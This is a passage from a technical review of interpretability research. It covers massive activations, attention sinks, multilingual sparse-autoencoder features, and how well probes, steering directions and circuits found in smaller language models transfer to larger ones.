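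Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how massive activations arise. In Llama-2-7B, the MLP in layer 2 writes them, and the residual stream carries them forward because layers only add to it. The MLP in layer 31, the second to last, then cancels them by adding almost exactly the opposite values. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also finds that they emerge abruptly in one layer.

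The MLPs in Llama multiply two projections of their input together. For the affected tokens, the output at coordinate *k* is approximately

λₖ (s · h)²,

where h is the input after normalisation, s is a particular direction and λₖ is a large constant. If h lies along s, squaring and multiplying make the output enormous. The affected coordinates share nearly the same s, so they all become massive at once and in nearly fixed proportions. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that a single coordinate of the MLP's input controls whether this happens, and that its position is fixed for each model.

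GPT-2's MLPs do not multiply two projections together, so they must produce massive activations in some other way. On Trott's axes, the function of these activations seems to carry over from GPT-2 to Llama, but the details of the mechanism do not.

### Why heads attend to the first token

Massive activations are closely related to attention sinks, which are tokens that attract a large share of attention whatever they mean. The usual explanation starts with the softmax function. If a head gives the earlier tokens scores x₁, x₂ and so on, the weight on token *j* is

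wⱼ = exp(xⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(xᵢ).

Attention weights are always positive and add up to 1, so a head cannot attend to nothing. This is a problem for a head that is useful only occasionally. An induction head, for instance, has nothing to copy at a token that has not occurred before. If it gives all ten tokens in its context a score of 0, each gets 10% of the weight, and the head adds an irrelevant mixture of their values to the residual stream.

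If the head instead gives the first token a score of 6, that token gets 97.8% of the weight and each of the others gets 0.2%. The head then outputs almost nothing if the first token's value vector is small. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) found that in Llama-3-8B this vector is much smaller than other tokens' value vectors. The first token also suits this role because every later token can attend to it.

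The massive activation makes the first token easy for attention heads to find. Layer normalisation divides a vector by its overall size, which at this token depends almost entirely on the massive values. All the other coordinates shrink to nearly zero, so the normalised vector is about the same for any first word. The key computed from that vector is also nearly constant, so heads can learn queries that match it.

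Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named the phenomenon in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, after trying to save memory by keeping only the most recent tokens. When Llama-2-13B could attend only to the latest 1,024 tokens of a long text, its perplexity was 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 reduced it to 5.40. Replacing those first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their position mattered much more than their meaning.

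How badly a model fails without its first tokens depends strongly on its family. In a similar test, the perplexity of Llama-2-7B rose from 9.59 to 3,360, while that of the larger Pythia-12B rose only from 12.09 to 21.62. The perplexity of a 160-million-parameter model that Xiao and colleagues trained rose from 18.05 to 27.87. Because Pythia-12B is larger than Llama-2-7B but degraded far less, the gap between Llama and the small model should not be taken as evidence that dependence on sinks rises sharply with size.

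### Sinks in a 14-million-parameter model

Gu and colleagues counted an attention head as having a sink if, on average, it gave more than 30% of its attention to the first token of a 64-token text. They found such heads even in Pythia-14M. The share of heads with a sink was 77% in GPT-2 XL, 92% in Llama-2-7B and 99% in Llama-3-8B. Pythia was the only one of the five families they compared in which larger models tended to have more obvious sinks.

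They also trained models with about 60 million parameters outside the embeddings. Sinks appeared between 1,000 and 2,000 steps, or one to two billion training tokens, which is about when induction heads form in Pythia. With much less training data, sinks did not form. Stronger weight decay produced more sinks, up to a point. But weight decay made rounding less harmful in experiments by Ahmadian and colleagues, which is another reason to treat sinks and outlier dimensions separately.

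In one experiment, the input was a single token repeated over and over. Attention sinks vanished in Llama and Mistral models but remained in 62% of GPT-2 XL's heads. In Llama, identical tokens all have identical vectors, so each one has a massive activation and none stands out. GPT-2 adds position embeddings to the residual stream, so the first token still differs from the rest.

### Designs that remove sinks

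If heads use the first token as a bias, a model with a built-in bias should not need it. Sun, Chen and colleagues tested this on a small GPT-2 by giving each head an extra key k′ and value v′ that training could adjust:

attention = softmax(Q [Kᵀ k′] / √d) [V; v′].

The model performed as well as an ordinary one and had no massive activations. Most of its attention went to the extra key. Gu and colleagues got a similar result with a learned key and a value fixed at zero, which suggests that the extra key mainly serves to absorb attention that heads don't use elsewhere.

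Removing the constraint that attention weights add up to 1 has the same effect. Gu and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model in which a sigmoid function sets each weight separately. The share of heads with a sink fell from 45% to about 2%, and the model had no massive activations. The loss rose slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10.

A team at Alibaba tested a different remedy on much more data. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiply each head's output Y by a gate computed from the current token's vector X:

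Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW),

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries, W is a trainable matrix and σ keeps each gate between 0 and 1. A head with nothing to contribute can close its gate. In their comparison, the average share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. Their models had 1.7 billion parameters, or 15 billion in a mixture-of-experts design, and they trained some of them on 3.5 trillion tokens. The gate also improved the 15-billion-parameter model's perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76, more than adding a larger number of parameters elsewhere did.

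Sinks and massive activations usually occur together, but neither requires the other. Sun, Canziani and colleagues suppressed massive activations by changing the normalisation, and the sinks remained. They could also suppress either one without making the model worse at predicting text. They attribute the overlap mainly to the common practice of normalising each layer's input instead of its output. They also found that sinks depend on the length of the training texts and steer some heads towards nearby words, so sinks may do more than absorb unused attention. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) argues that ordinary softmax attention cannot do without sinks, based on tasks that depend on a trigger.

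These designs could mislead anyone who compares models across generations. A large gated model may lack the sinks found in Pythia-14M because of its attention design. Attention design may also explain some differences in how concentrated circuits are.

### What extreme values do to interpretability measures

Researchers often compare two activation vectors u and v by their cosine similarity, which is a sum over coordinates:

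cos(u, v) = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

A few very large coordinates can therefore determine the result. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured this effect in GPT-2 small, where two randomly chosen tokens had an average similarity of 0.885 in the last layer. Three of the 768 coordinates contributed 97% of that similarity. Without these three, the similarities accounted for only 23% of the variation in the original ones.

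The coordinates that dominated the similarity were not the ones whose removal changed the model's predictions most. Timkey and van Schijndel removed coordinates only in the last four layers, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the damage reported in *BERT Busters* and *LLM.int8()*. Kovaleva and colleagues also found that disabling BERT's outliers in the last layer alone did little harm.

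Subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation gives all coordinates comparable influence on cosine similarity. After this step, cosine similarity agreed better with people's judgements of word similarity, and later layers no longer seemed to represent words worse than earlier ones. Without it, researchers comparing models of several sizes could mistake a change in a few outlier dimensions for a change in how the models represent meaning.

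Sparse autoencoders should have a similar problem, because their training minimises the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖². An error of 1% in reconstructing Llama-2-7B's largest activation adds about 690 to this sum. Predicting zero for all 4,096 coordinates at an ordinary token would add only about 160 if each had the median magnitude of 0.2. Training on unadjusted activations would therefore strongly favour using features to reconstruct a constant that carries no information about the text. Leaving out the affected tokens or rescaling the activations first would reduce this effect.

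Attention sinks also make attention patterns harder to interpret. A head that attends to the first token most of the time may look inactive on average but still be decisive at the few tokens where it has something to copy. Ablating parts of early layers could also remove whatever triggers a massive activation, which could disrupt nearly every later head. This might partly explain why removing the first layer's attention in Qwen2.5 damaged unrelated tasks in Venkatesh's experiments. Measuring the massive activations before and after the ablation would be an easy way to check this.

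## Abstract, multilingual and multimodal features

Many of the features researchers first found in small language models are shallow, such as one that responds to a particular script. In large models, they have found features that respond to the same thing in several languages and even in pictures. These features are more abstract because they respond to a shared meaning in inputs that look nothing alike. Model size may not explain the difference, since the large models also learned from more languages and researchers studied them with much larger sparse autoencoders.

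### From Arabic script to the Golden Gate Bridge

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons on 100 billion tokens, then trained sparse autoencoders on the neurons' activations. One feature is active on Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the training tokens are in this script, but they make up 81% of the tokens that activate the feature and 98% of those that activate it strongly. Ablating the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. A second model, which differed only in its random seed, had a feature whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the first.

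The feature also responds to Persian and Urdu, but both are written in Arabic script. Nothing about it suggests that the model connects an Arabic word with an English word of the same meaning.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the same method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model that accepts text and images. They found a feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. They gave the model the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek, after removing any English in brackets. In each language, this feature had a higher average activation than any other. It was also active on pictures of the bridge, even though the autoencoder was trained only on text. When the researchers set the feature to ten times its highest normal value, the model described itself as the Golden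 Gate Bridge.

Another feature responds to mistakes in computer code. It is active on division by zero and on the misspelled variable name "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. Setting it to a high value made the model predict an error message for correct code. Setting it to a strongly negative value made the model predict the output that faulty code would have produced without the mistake.

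Anthropic called the one-layer model's features "rather superficial" compared with those in Sonnet. However, Templeton and colleagues deliberately looked for sophisticated features in Sonnet, so their examples don't show how common such features are.

### What else differed between the two studies

| | One-layer model | Claude 3 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Text | Text and images |
| Activations studied | MLP neurons | Residual stream at the middle layer |
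| Number of SAE features | 512 to 131,072 | About 1, 4 and 34 million |
| SAE features active per token | Varied between autoencoders | Fewer than 300 on average |

Templeton and colleagues report that autoencoders systematically need more features to represent rarer concepts. In Sonnet, the autoencoder with 1 million features had a feature for popular tourist attractions, including the Golden Gate Bridge, while the feature for the bridge itself came from the autoencoder with 34 million features. An autoencoder as small as those used on the one-layer model might have missed the bridge in a language model of any size.

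The size of the autoencoder does not explain abstraction well. The extra features in a larger autoencoder mainly allow finer distinctions, such as a feature for a single bridge rather than for tourist attractions in general. Even the smallest of the three autoencoders had a feature for mistakes in code.

Training data and depth are more likely causes. A model that takes only text cannot have a feature for images, however large it is. A one-layer model has only one attention step to gather the tokens of a name, and no later layer to connect the name with its translations. The two studies therefore provide little evidence about the effect of parameter count.

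### Opposites in three languages

The Anthropic team that traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 also had the model complete the sentence 'The opposite of "small" is' in English, French and Chinese. The team used a cross-layer transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but reconstructs the outputs of the MLP layers, so researchers can trace how features in one layer affect features in later ones.

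In all three languages, features for "small" and for opposites led to features for "large". Other features tracked the language of the prompt and determined which word for "large" the model produced. The groups that the team considered multilingual contained 27 features, 20 of which were active on all three prompts. Only 10 were influential enough to remain in the simplified circuit for every prompt, so the three circuits were similar but not identical.

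The team then changed one part of the computation at a time. When it replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt. Replacing the features for "small" with features for "hot" made the model give the opposite of "hot", again in the prompt's language. Replacing the language features changed the language of the answer.

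These interventions are good evidence that the three languages share steps of the computation, not just features that happen to be active together. However, the synonym features dominated only at about four times their normal strength. The method also does not trace the part of the circuit that changes where attention heads attend. English also has a special role, because the features for "large" often affect the English word more directly than the French or Chinese one.

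Anthropic described the result as evidence of a conceptual space shared between languages. To see how general the sharing is, the team took paragraphs on many topics, with French and Chinese translations, and recorded which features were active anywhere in each version. For each layer and pair of languages, it calculated

overlap = features active in both versions ÷ features active in at least one.

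For example, if 600 features are active in the English version, 500 in the French one and 300 in both, the overlap is 300 of 800 distinct features, or 37.5%. The team used unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages as a baseline.

Translations shared few features in the first and last layers and many more in the middle. The overlap was higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between Chinese and the two European languages. This is the most direct evidence that sharing increases with size, but it comes from only two models. Anthropic does not publish the sizes of its Claude models, and differences in training data or in the transcoders could also have raised the overlap.

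Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, found that overlap also rises with the length of the text. Overlap scores from texts of different lengths are therefore not directly comparable. One possible reason for the rise is that features unrelated to meaning, such as those for position in the text, dominate the score. To test this, they measured the overlap between the first sentences of paired English and French paragraphs, and between the last sentences, which are about as long on average. The last sentences shared more features, but when the paragraphs were unrelated, the first sentences shared more. Jermyn and Gurnee take this as preliminary evidence that the model builds up a fuller representation of the meaning over the course of a text.

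### Shared representations in open models

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, compared Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. In one task, the model had to translate a word such as the French "fleur" into Chinese. The researchers used the logit lens to track the probability of the Chinese word and of its English equivalent, "flower", at each layer. Neither word was at all likely in the first half of the layers. The English word then became more likely, and the Chinese word overtook it only near the end. All three sizes showed this pattern.

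About 90% of Llama 2's training text is English, and Wendler and colleagues suggest that the activation vector in its middle layers represents concepts that lie closer to English words than to words in other languages. They do not conclude that the model first translates everything into English, because most of the vector in these layers points in directions that have little effect on the choice of the next word, and the logit lens does not show what those directions contain.

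The tokenizer may contribute to the pattern. When the task was to repeat a Chinese word, that word became likely about as early as its English translation. In German, French and Russian, the English translation still became likely first. The researchers chose only Chinese words that were single tokens, whereas just 13% of the Russian words were single tokens.

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, looked for shared grammar in Llama-3-8B, whose training text is mostly English, and Aya-23-8B, which is designed for 23 languages. For each language and each grammatical concept, such as number or tense, they trained a probe to detect the concept in the model's activations. They found the 32 SAE features that most influenced each probe.

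For some concepts, the overlap between languages reached 50%. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender. Ablating every feature shared by at least two languages reduced the average accuracy of the probes in Llama 3 to 61%, which is close to chance. Ablating only the most widely shared quarter of them reduced it to 64%, so a small number of features caused most of the drop.

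The overlap was similar in the two models, so a balanced mixture of languages does not seem necessary for sharing. Both models have 8 billion parameters, so the comparison does not test the effect of size.

### Truth, place and time

Probes have also found concepts that become easier to read from the activations of larger models. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gave models the names of places and trained probes to predict their coordinates with a linear formula:

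(latitude, longitude) = Wh + b,

where h is the activation vector and W and b are fitted to the data. They used the same method to date historical figures, works of art and news headlines. The predictions became more accurate with size, both in Pythia and in Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Llama 2 did much better than Pythia, which Gurnee and Tegmark attributed to training on about 2 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion.

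In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied simple true and false statements in the same three sizes of Llama 2. They concluded that sufficiently large models represent truth linearly. In the larger models, a direction that separated true from false statements on one topic was more likely to work on other topics.

A probe can be more accurate on a larger model even if that model doesn't represent the concept more abstractly. If a small model has never learned where a town is, no probe can read the town's location from its activations, even if the model represents places it does know in the same format as a larger one. A fairer comparison would use only facts that every model knows. The activation vectors also have twice as many coordinates in the largest Llama 2 model as in the smallest, which gives the probe more inputs. The comparison for truth starts at 7 billion parameters,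 so it includes no small models.

### Sharing in small multilingual models

Most small models researchers have studied, including GPT-2 small and Pythia, learned almost entirely from English, so their training did little to encourage features that work across languages. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues therefore trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese for *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025). Their main models had 12 layers and about 178 million parameters, not much more than GPT-2 small.

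For each transcoder feature, they counted the text samples in each language that activated it. If p is the share of these samples that are in a given language, the feature's multilingual score is

score = −(Σ p log p) / log 5,

with the sum taken over the five languages. A feature that is equally active in all five scores 1, one that is equally active in two scores 0.43, and one that is active in only one scores 0.

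The average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the end. This pattern appeared whether English made up 90% or 20% of the training text, and also in a model trained without English. Anthropic found the same pattern in its much larger model. Harrasse and colleagues also found it in Llama-3.2-1B. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports that in the same Llama model, features shared by 9 to 15 languages are mostly in the early to middle layers.

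The pattern was absent in models with four layers and about 68 million parameters, where every layer had a similar score. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that the pattern may require a minimum model size. But these models were also much shallower and were trained on simple stories instead of web pages. Depth seems a likely reason, since four layers leave little room for separate stages at the beginning, middle and end.

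Small models can therefore share features between languages if their training text allows it. They may still share less than large models do, and the shared features may be less abstract. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that some of the most consistently shared features in larger models respond to sentence-ending punctuation. A feature for full stops would score highly on most measures of sharing without representing any concept.

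*On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026) reports that Finnish sentences and their English translations have similar activations in the middle layers of the models it examined. But the similarity between Finnish sentences and random English ones followed the same pattern across layers. Without unrelated sentences as a baseline, a researcher could mistake a general property of the middle layers for evidence of shared meaning.

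### Training length and tokenizers

Languages can come to share more features during training while the number of parameters stays the same. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) studied checkpoints of BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model with about a billion parameters, after 6, 55 and 341 billion training tokens. They used a crosscoder, a version of the sparse autoencoder that learns one set of features for several checkpoints, and identified the ten features that mattered most for verb agreement in each language.

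After 6 billion tokens, many of these features worked in only one language. By 341 billion, the languages shared considerably more of them, even though the model had already been about as accurate at 55 billion. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features than the languages written in the Latin alphabet, and most of the features Hindi shared were for punctuation and brackets. These results come from a single middle layer and a small sample of ten features per language.

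Other studies also suggest that training affects how much models share representations across languages. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) reports that even models trained separately, each on a single language, represent translated sentences more similarly as their training text grows from 5 to 1,000 megabytes. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) found that newer models have a larger share of neurons that serve several languages than older models of comparable size. A researcher comparing a large recent model with a small old one could mistakenly attribute both effects to model size.

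In *Alignment without Transfer*, von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026) trained 39 models with about a billion parameters each to isolate the effect of the tokenizer. All the tokenizers had 64,000 tokens, but some covered 419 languages and others only 20, five or two. A tokenizer that covers fewer languages can include more whole words from each.

The measure of alignment was how often a sentence's activations were closer to those of its translation than to those of any other sentence, in both directions. Alignment between English and German first reached 90% in layer 13 of 16 with the 419-language tokenizer and in layer 10 with the two-language tokenizer. The two languages were well aligned in the later layers with either tokenizer, so the size of the tokenizer's effect depends on which layer is examined.

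Better alignment did not make the languages more useful to each other. Von Rad and colleagues measured this benefit as

transfer = (loss of one-language model − loss of two-language model) / loss of one-language model,

after both models had seen the same amount of text in the language tested. Average transfer with each kind of tokenizer was within half a percentage point of the average for all four kinds, both into English and into the other languages. Adding English text helped with French, made little difference to German and slightly hurt Arabic and Chinese, whichever tokenizer the models used. Two languages can therefore have similar representations in a model without gaining much from each other's training data.

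Good evidence shows that multilingual text, longer training and better tokenizers increase sharing between languages, but there is much less evidence that size alone does. The BLOOM models would be suitable for testing the effect of size because, according to *Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training* (2024), the versions with 560 million, 1.1 billion and 1.7 billion parameters share a tokenizer and were trained on about the same 341 billion tokens. Researchers could train autoencoders with the same number of features at matching depths in each model, then measure how much the features overlap between languages on the same translated texts, leaving out features for punctuation.

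## Using a small model to predict a larger one

In most of the studies so far, researchers examined two models separately and then compared the results. A stricter test is to apply something learned from one model to another and see whether it works. Merullo and colleagues did this by hand when they used the circuit from GPT-2 small to predict the effect of an intervention in GPT-2 medium. Since 2025, several teams have tried to automate this by fitting a map between two models. If such maps worked across large differences in size, researchers could do the demanding work on a small model and transfer the results to a much larger one.

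### How to carry a direction into another model

Activation vectors in two models usually have different lengths, and their coordinates do not correspond, so a direction found in model A is useless in model B until someone translates it. To do this, researchers run both models on the same text, record the activations at one layer of each, and look for the matrix M and the vector b that make

h_B ≈ M h_A + b

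as accurate as possible. The text needs no labels.

A steering direction is a vector that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, for example to make its text more positive. It is usually the difference between the average activations on two kinds of text. If Mx + b maps an activation x in model A to one in model B, the constant b cancels when one average is subtracted from the other, so a steering direction v in model A becomes Mv in model B.

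A probe needs a different rule, as Sadeghi and Becker explain in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026). To use A's probe w on model B, researchers first translate B's activations into A's space with a second map, N, and then apply the probe:

w · (N h_B + c) = (Nᵀw) · h_B + constant.

The carried probe is therefore Nᵀw, which generally differs from Mw.

Researchers also have to decide which layers of the two models to connect. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) uses maps that can combine all the layers of the first model. Across 42 pairs of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, each layer of the second model corresponded to a band of neighbouring layers in the first. Restricting the map to a single layer made the match worse.

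The usual score compares the carried tool with one built in model B itself:

recovery = (result with carried tool − result with no tool) / (result with B's own tool − result with no tool).

If B's own direction raises the share of positive reviews from 10% to 90%, and the carried direction raises it from 10% to 50%, recovery is 50% because the second increase is half the first.

Tests of whether a direction transfers between models need random directions as a control. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Syed transferred a direction for misaligned behaviour across four model families. It changed the models' behaviour, but random directions changed it about as much. Matching the performance of directions found in the target model can also mean little if those directions barely improve on the baseline. According to *Activation Steering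 Transfer to Agents* (2026), Agarwal's transferred directions succeeded 71.0% of the time and the target model's own directions 68.0%, but the baseline was already 65.7%.

### Features and steering directions within one family

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted maps between Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, between GPT-2 small and medium, and between Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In one test, the smaller model processed a text up to a middle layer, the map translated its activations, and the larger model finished the computation. With GPT-2, the combined model's loss was 3.08, almost the same as GPT-2 small's 3.07 and well above GPT-2 medium's 2.77. In the other two families, the combined model did worse than the small model alone.

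They also transferred whole sparse autoencoders from smaller models to larger ones. The smaller Gemma model's autoencoder left 21% of the variation in that model's activations unexplained, and 42% in the larger model's. Some loss is unavoidable because the transferred features come from a space of 2,304 dimensions and cannot cover all 3,584 dimensions of the larger model's activations. The transferred autoencoder was more useful as a starting point for training. In Pythia, starting from it took 30 to 50% less computation than training from scratch to explain about 90% of the variation. That saving assumes the small model's autoencoder already exists.

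Steering gave uneven results. The table shows how often the larger Gemma model replied in another language, without being asked to, when a direction was used to steer it towards that language.

| Language | Larger model's own direction | Direction carried from the smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 55% | 0% |
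| French | 9% | 69% |
| Italian | 7% | 56% |

Directions for languages that are common in web text tended to carry over better. In French and Italian, the carried-over direction did far better than the native one, which worked badly for unknown reasons. Recovery above 100% may therefore only mean that the native direction worked badly.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues found a related pattern among GPT-2's features. They rewrote sentences with the same structure but different content, so that "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become a sentence about someone fostering animals. Features that were active on every version, such as one for the last comma in a list, mostly carried over. Features tied to the content tended to carry over either well or badly. The team suggests larger models may use their extra dimensions mostly for more specific meanings. If so, a small model is a better guide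 to how a larger one represents sentence structure than to how it represents rare subjects.

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, propose that a linear map exists between any two models with the same tokenizer and training data, because both draw on one shared set of features. They found that steering directions from the smaller Gemma 2 model had much the same effect in the larger model as the larger model's own directions. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports similar success in transferring directions from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to the 8-billion-parameter version, using a map fitted only to the vectors that turn final activations into logits. *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (2025) covers eleven concepts,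 including honesty and sentiment, and also finds that directions from smaller models can steer larger ones.

### Reading sentiment and correctness across 110 pairs

Armstrong and colleagues tested all 110 ordered pairs of 11 chat models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Their sentiment probe was the difference between a model's average activations on 50 positive and 50 negative reviews. Their correctness direction was the average difference in activations between right and wrong answers to 50 questions, and they used it to choose among the possible answers to science exam questions (ARC-Challenge) and questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA).

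| Text used to fit the map | Sentiment, accuracy | ARC-Challenge, recovery | TruthfulQA, recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,400 ordinary questions | 81.7% | 16% | 77% |
| The same, plus unlabelled examples of the task | 89.6% | 88% | 98% |
| The same, plus similar examples from other datasets | 88.6% | 73% | 82% |
| School mathematics problems only | 57.5% | −66% | 15% |
| Control: random direction carried by the first map | 47.5% | −149% | −3% |

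The models' own sentiment probes averaged 89.5%, so the carried probe was just as good with suitable text. Negative recovery means the model chose answers better without the carried direction.

The first map recovered only 16% of the benefit on ARC, even though the ordinary questions already included 600 from that test. Those questions came without answers, while the correctness direction is applied to a question followed by a possible answer. The map has to cover the same kind of input as the tool, not just the same subject.

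The reason lies in how Armstrong and colleagues fit the map. They use ridge regression, which penalises large entries in M with a strength λ. If the activations vary by a total amount s along some direction, and the two models really are linearly related, the map is expected to carry over a share

s / (s + λ)

of what it should. When s is nine times λ, that share is 90%. When the text does not vary along the direction at all, the share is zero. Mathematics problems are neither enthusiastic nor disappointed, so a map fitted to them contains little information about sentiment.

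This also explains why the maps between models in *Thinking in Different Spaces* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026) failed when moved from one domain to another, with an average R² of −3.83. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average, so these maps did much worse than always predicting the average. In the newer study, maps fitted to one of nine domains had an average R² of 0.48 on that domain and −1.94 on the other eight. A single map fitted to all nine domains reached 0.47.

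The size gap made little difference to a third tool, a direction that makes a model refuse requests. With suitable text, the direction from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model made the 70-billion-parameter version refuse harmless requests as effectively as the larger model's own direction did. Agarwal found that steering across architectures gets worse below about 1.7 billion parameters, but Armstrong and colleagues saw no such drop in their two smallest models. The smallest is still about eight times the size of GPT-2 small.

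### Carrying a circuit

A circuit is harder to carry than a direction because it consists of components, and two models have different numbers of them. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, start with a list s of importance scores, one for each attention head and MLP layer in the smaller model. A matrix W converts it into scores for the larger model's components, and a sigmoid function σ turns those into a mask:

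m = σ(sW).

Each entry of m is between 0 and 1 and sets how much of a component's normal activation to keep, with the rest coming from a corrupted prompt. Training adjusts W to match the masked model's predictions to the normal ones, with a penalty for keeping too much of the normal activations. This requires many runs of the larger model, so the method saves work only if researchers reuse W for other tasks.

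Shao and colleagues used six tasks: the Mary-and-John task, multiple-choice questions, addition, subtraction, and easier and harder science questions. They scored each circuit by keeping different shares of the components and averaging the resulting faithfulness. An untrained W scored about 0.25. The table compares circuits carried over by a W trained only on the other tasks with circuits found by direct attribution, which calculates the importance scores in the larger model itself. The Qwen averages leave out addition.

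| Models | Increase in parameters | Carried circuit | Direct attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B to 3B | 3-fold | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3, 1B to 8B | 8-fold | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3, 3B to 8B | 2.7-fold | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 1.5B | 3-fold | 0.29 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 3B | 6-fold | 0.29 | 0.87 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B to 3B | 2-fold | 0.31 | 0.87 |

Shao and colleagues conclude that transfer is partial and weakens as the size gap grows. Transfer does weaken relative to direct attribution between the first two rows, but only because direct attribution improved. The carried circuits scored about the same in both. The carried circuit scored lower going from 3 to 8 billion parameters than from 1 to 8 billion, even though the size gap was smaller. In Qwen2.5, the carried circuits were barely better than the untrained baseline even for a twofold increase in size. Model family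 seems to matter more than the size gap in these results.

The carried circuit's wins over direct attribution are also less impressive than they sound. From 1 to 3 billion parameters, the clearest were on addition (0.51 against 0.26) and subtraction (0.49 against 0.25). Direct attribution did no better than an untrained W on those two tasks, and it was slightly ahead on average on the other four.

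Shao and colleagues suggest that the smaller model may give a cleaner signal. However, what appears to be the same attribution method scored only 0.25 on both arithmetic tasks in the 1-billion-parameter model. W may therefore supply much of the information itself, since it was trained on the larger model and, for the subtraction test, its training included addition. Scrambling the small model's scores gave mixed evidence. It removed the whole gain on subtraction but lowered the score on the easier science questions only from 0.47 to 0.40.

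GPT-2 is a useful check because its circuit for the Mary-and-John task is well understood. The circuit found by direct attribution on GPT-2 medium scored 1.42 (scores can exceed 1 because a circuit can favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does). The circuit transferred from GPT-2 small scored 0.22, even with a W trained on this task. Merullo and colleagues had found that GPT-2 medium contains every class of head in the original circuit, so a failed transfer does not show that two models use different algorithms.

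### What a successful transfer shows

A successful transfer is good evidence that two models represent something in corresponding ways, but much weaker evidence that they compute it in the same way. Suppose one model adds numbers by rotation and another uses separate rules. If both represent the sum along some direction, a map can match those directions, and a probe for the sum trained on one model will work on the other. The map is fitted to the results of the computation, so it contains no information about the earlier steps.

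A successful probe also does not show that the model uses the information the probe reads. *Convergence Without Understanding* tested probes that predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. On other models, the probes were right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the information that such probes rely on changed only 1.5 to 5.5% of the models' answers. The study also found that early layers are more similar across models than late ones, so tools that read the input may transfer better than tools that study the model's reasoning.

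Steering is a stronger test than probing because the direction has to affect the rest of the model's computation. Sadeghi and Becker compared the two in three models from different families, with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Probes carried from one model to another kept 81 to 91% of their above-chance performance. Steering directions kept a smaller share of their effect than probes did in 11 of 12 comparisons, although nine of the 12 were inconclusive by criteria the researchers had set in advance. The models are similar in size, so size is unlikely to be the main reason for the difference.

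A feature transferred to a larger model may have other effects besides the expected one. Chen, Merullo and colleagues transferred a feature from GPT-2 small that increases a later head's attention to the first token, which largely switches that head off. In GPT-2 medium, the feature did the same to one head but had the opposite effect on another.

Working with image models, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, joined parts of different networks with a trained layer and found that the combination could work even if the networks had learned entirely different tasks. It could also work when clustered random noise replaced the first network. This method judges similarity by how well the combined network performs, but a trained connection can produce good performance without any shared information. Most of the language-model maps are less exposed to this problem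 because researchers fit them to match activations on unlabelled text, while the circuit method is more exposed because it trains W on the larger model's output.

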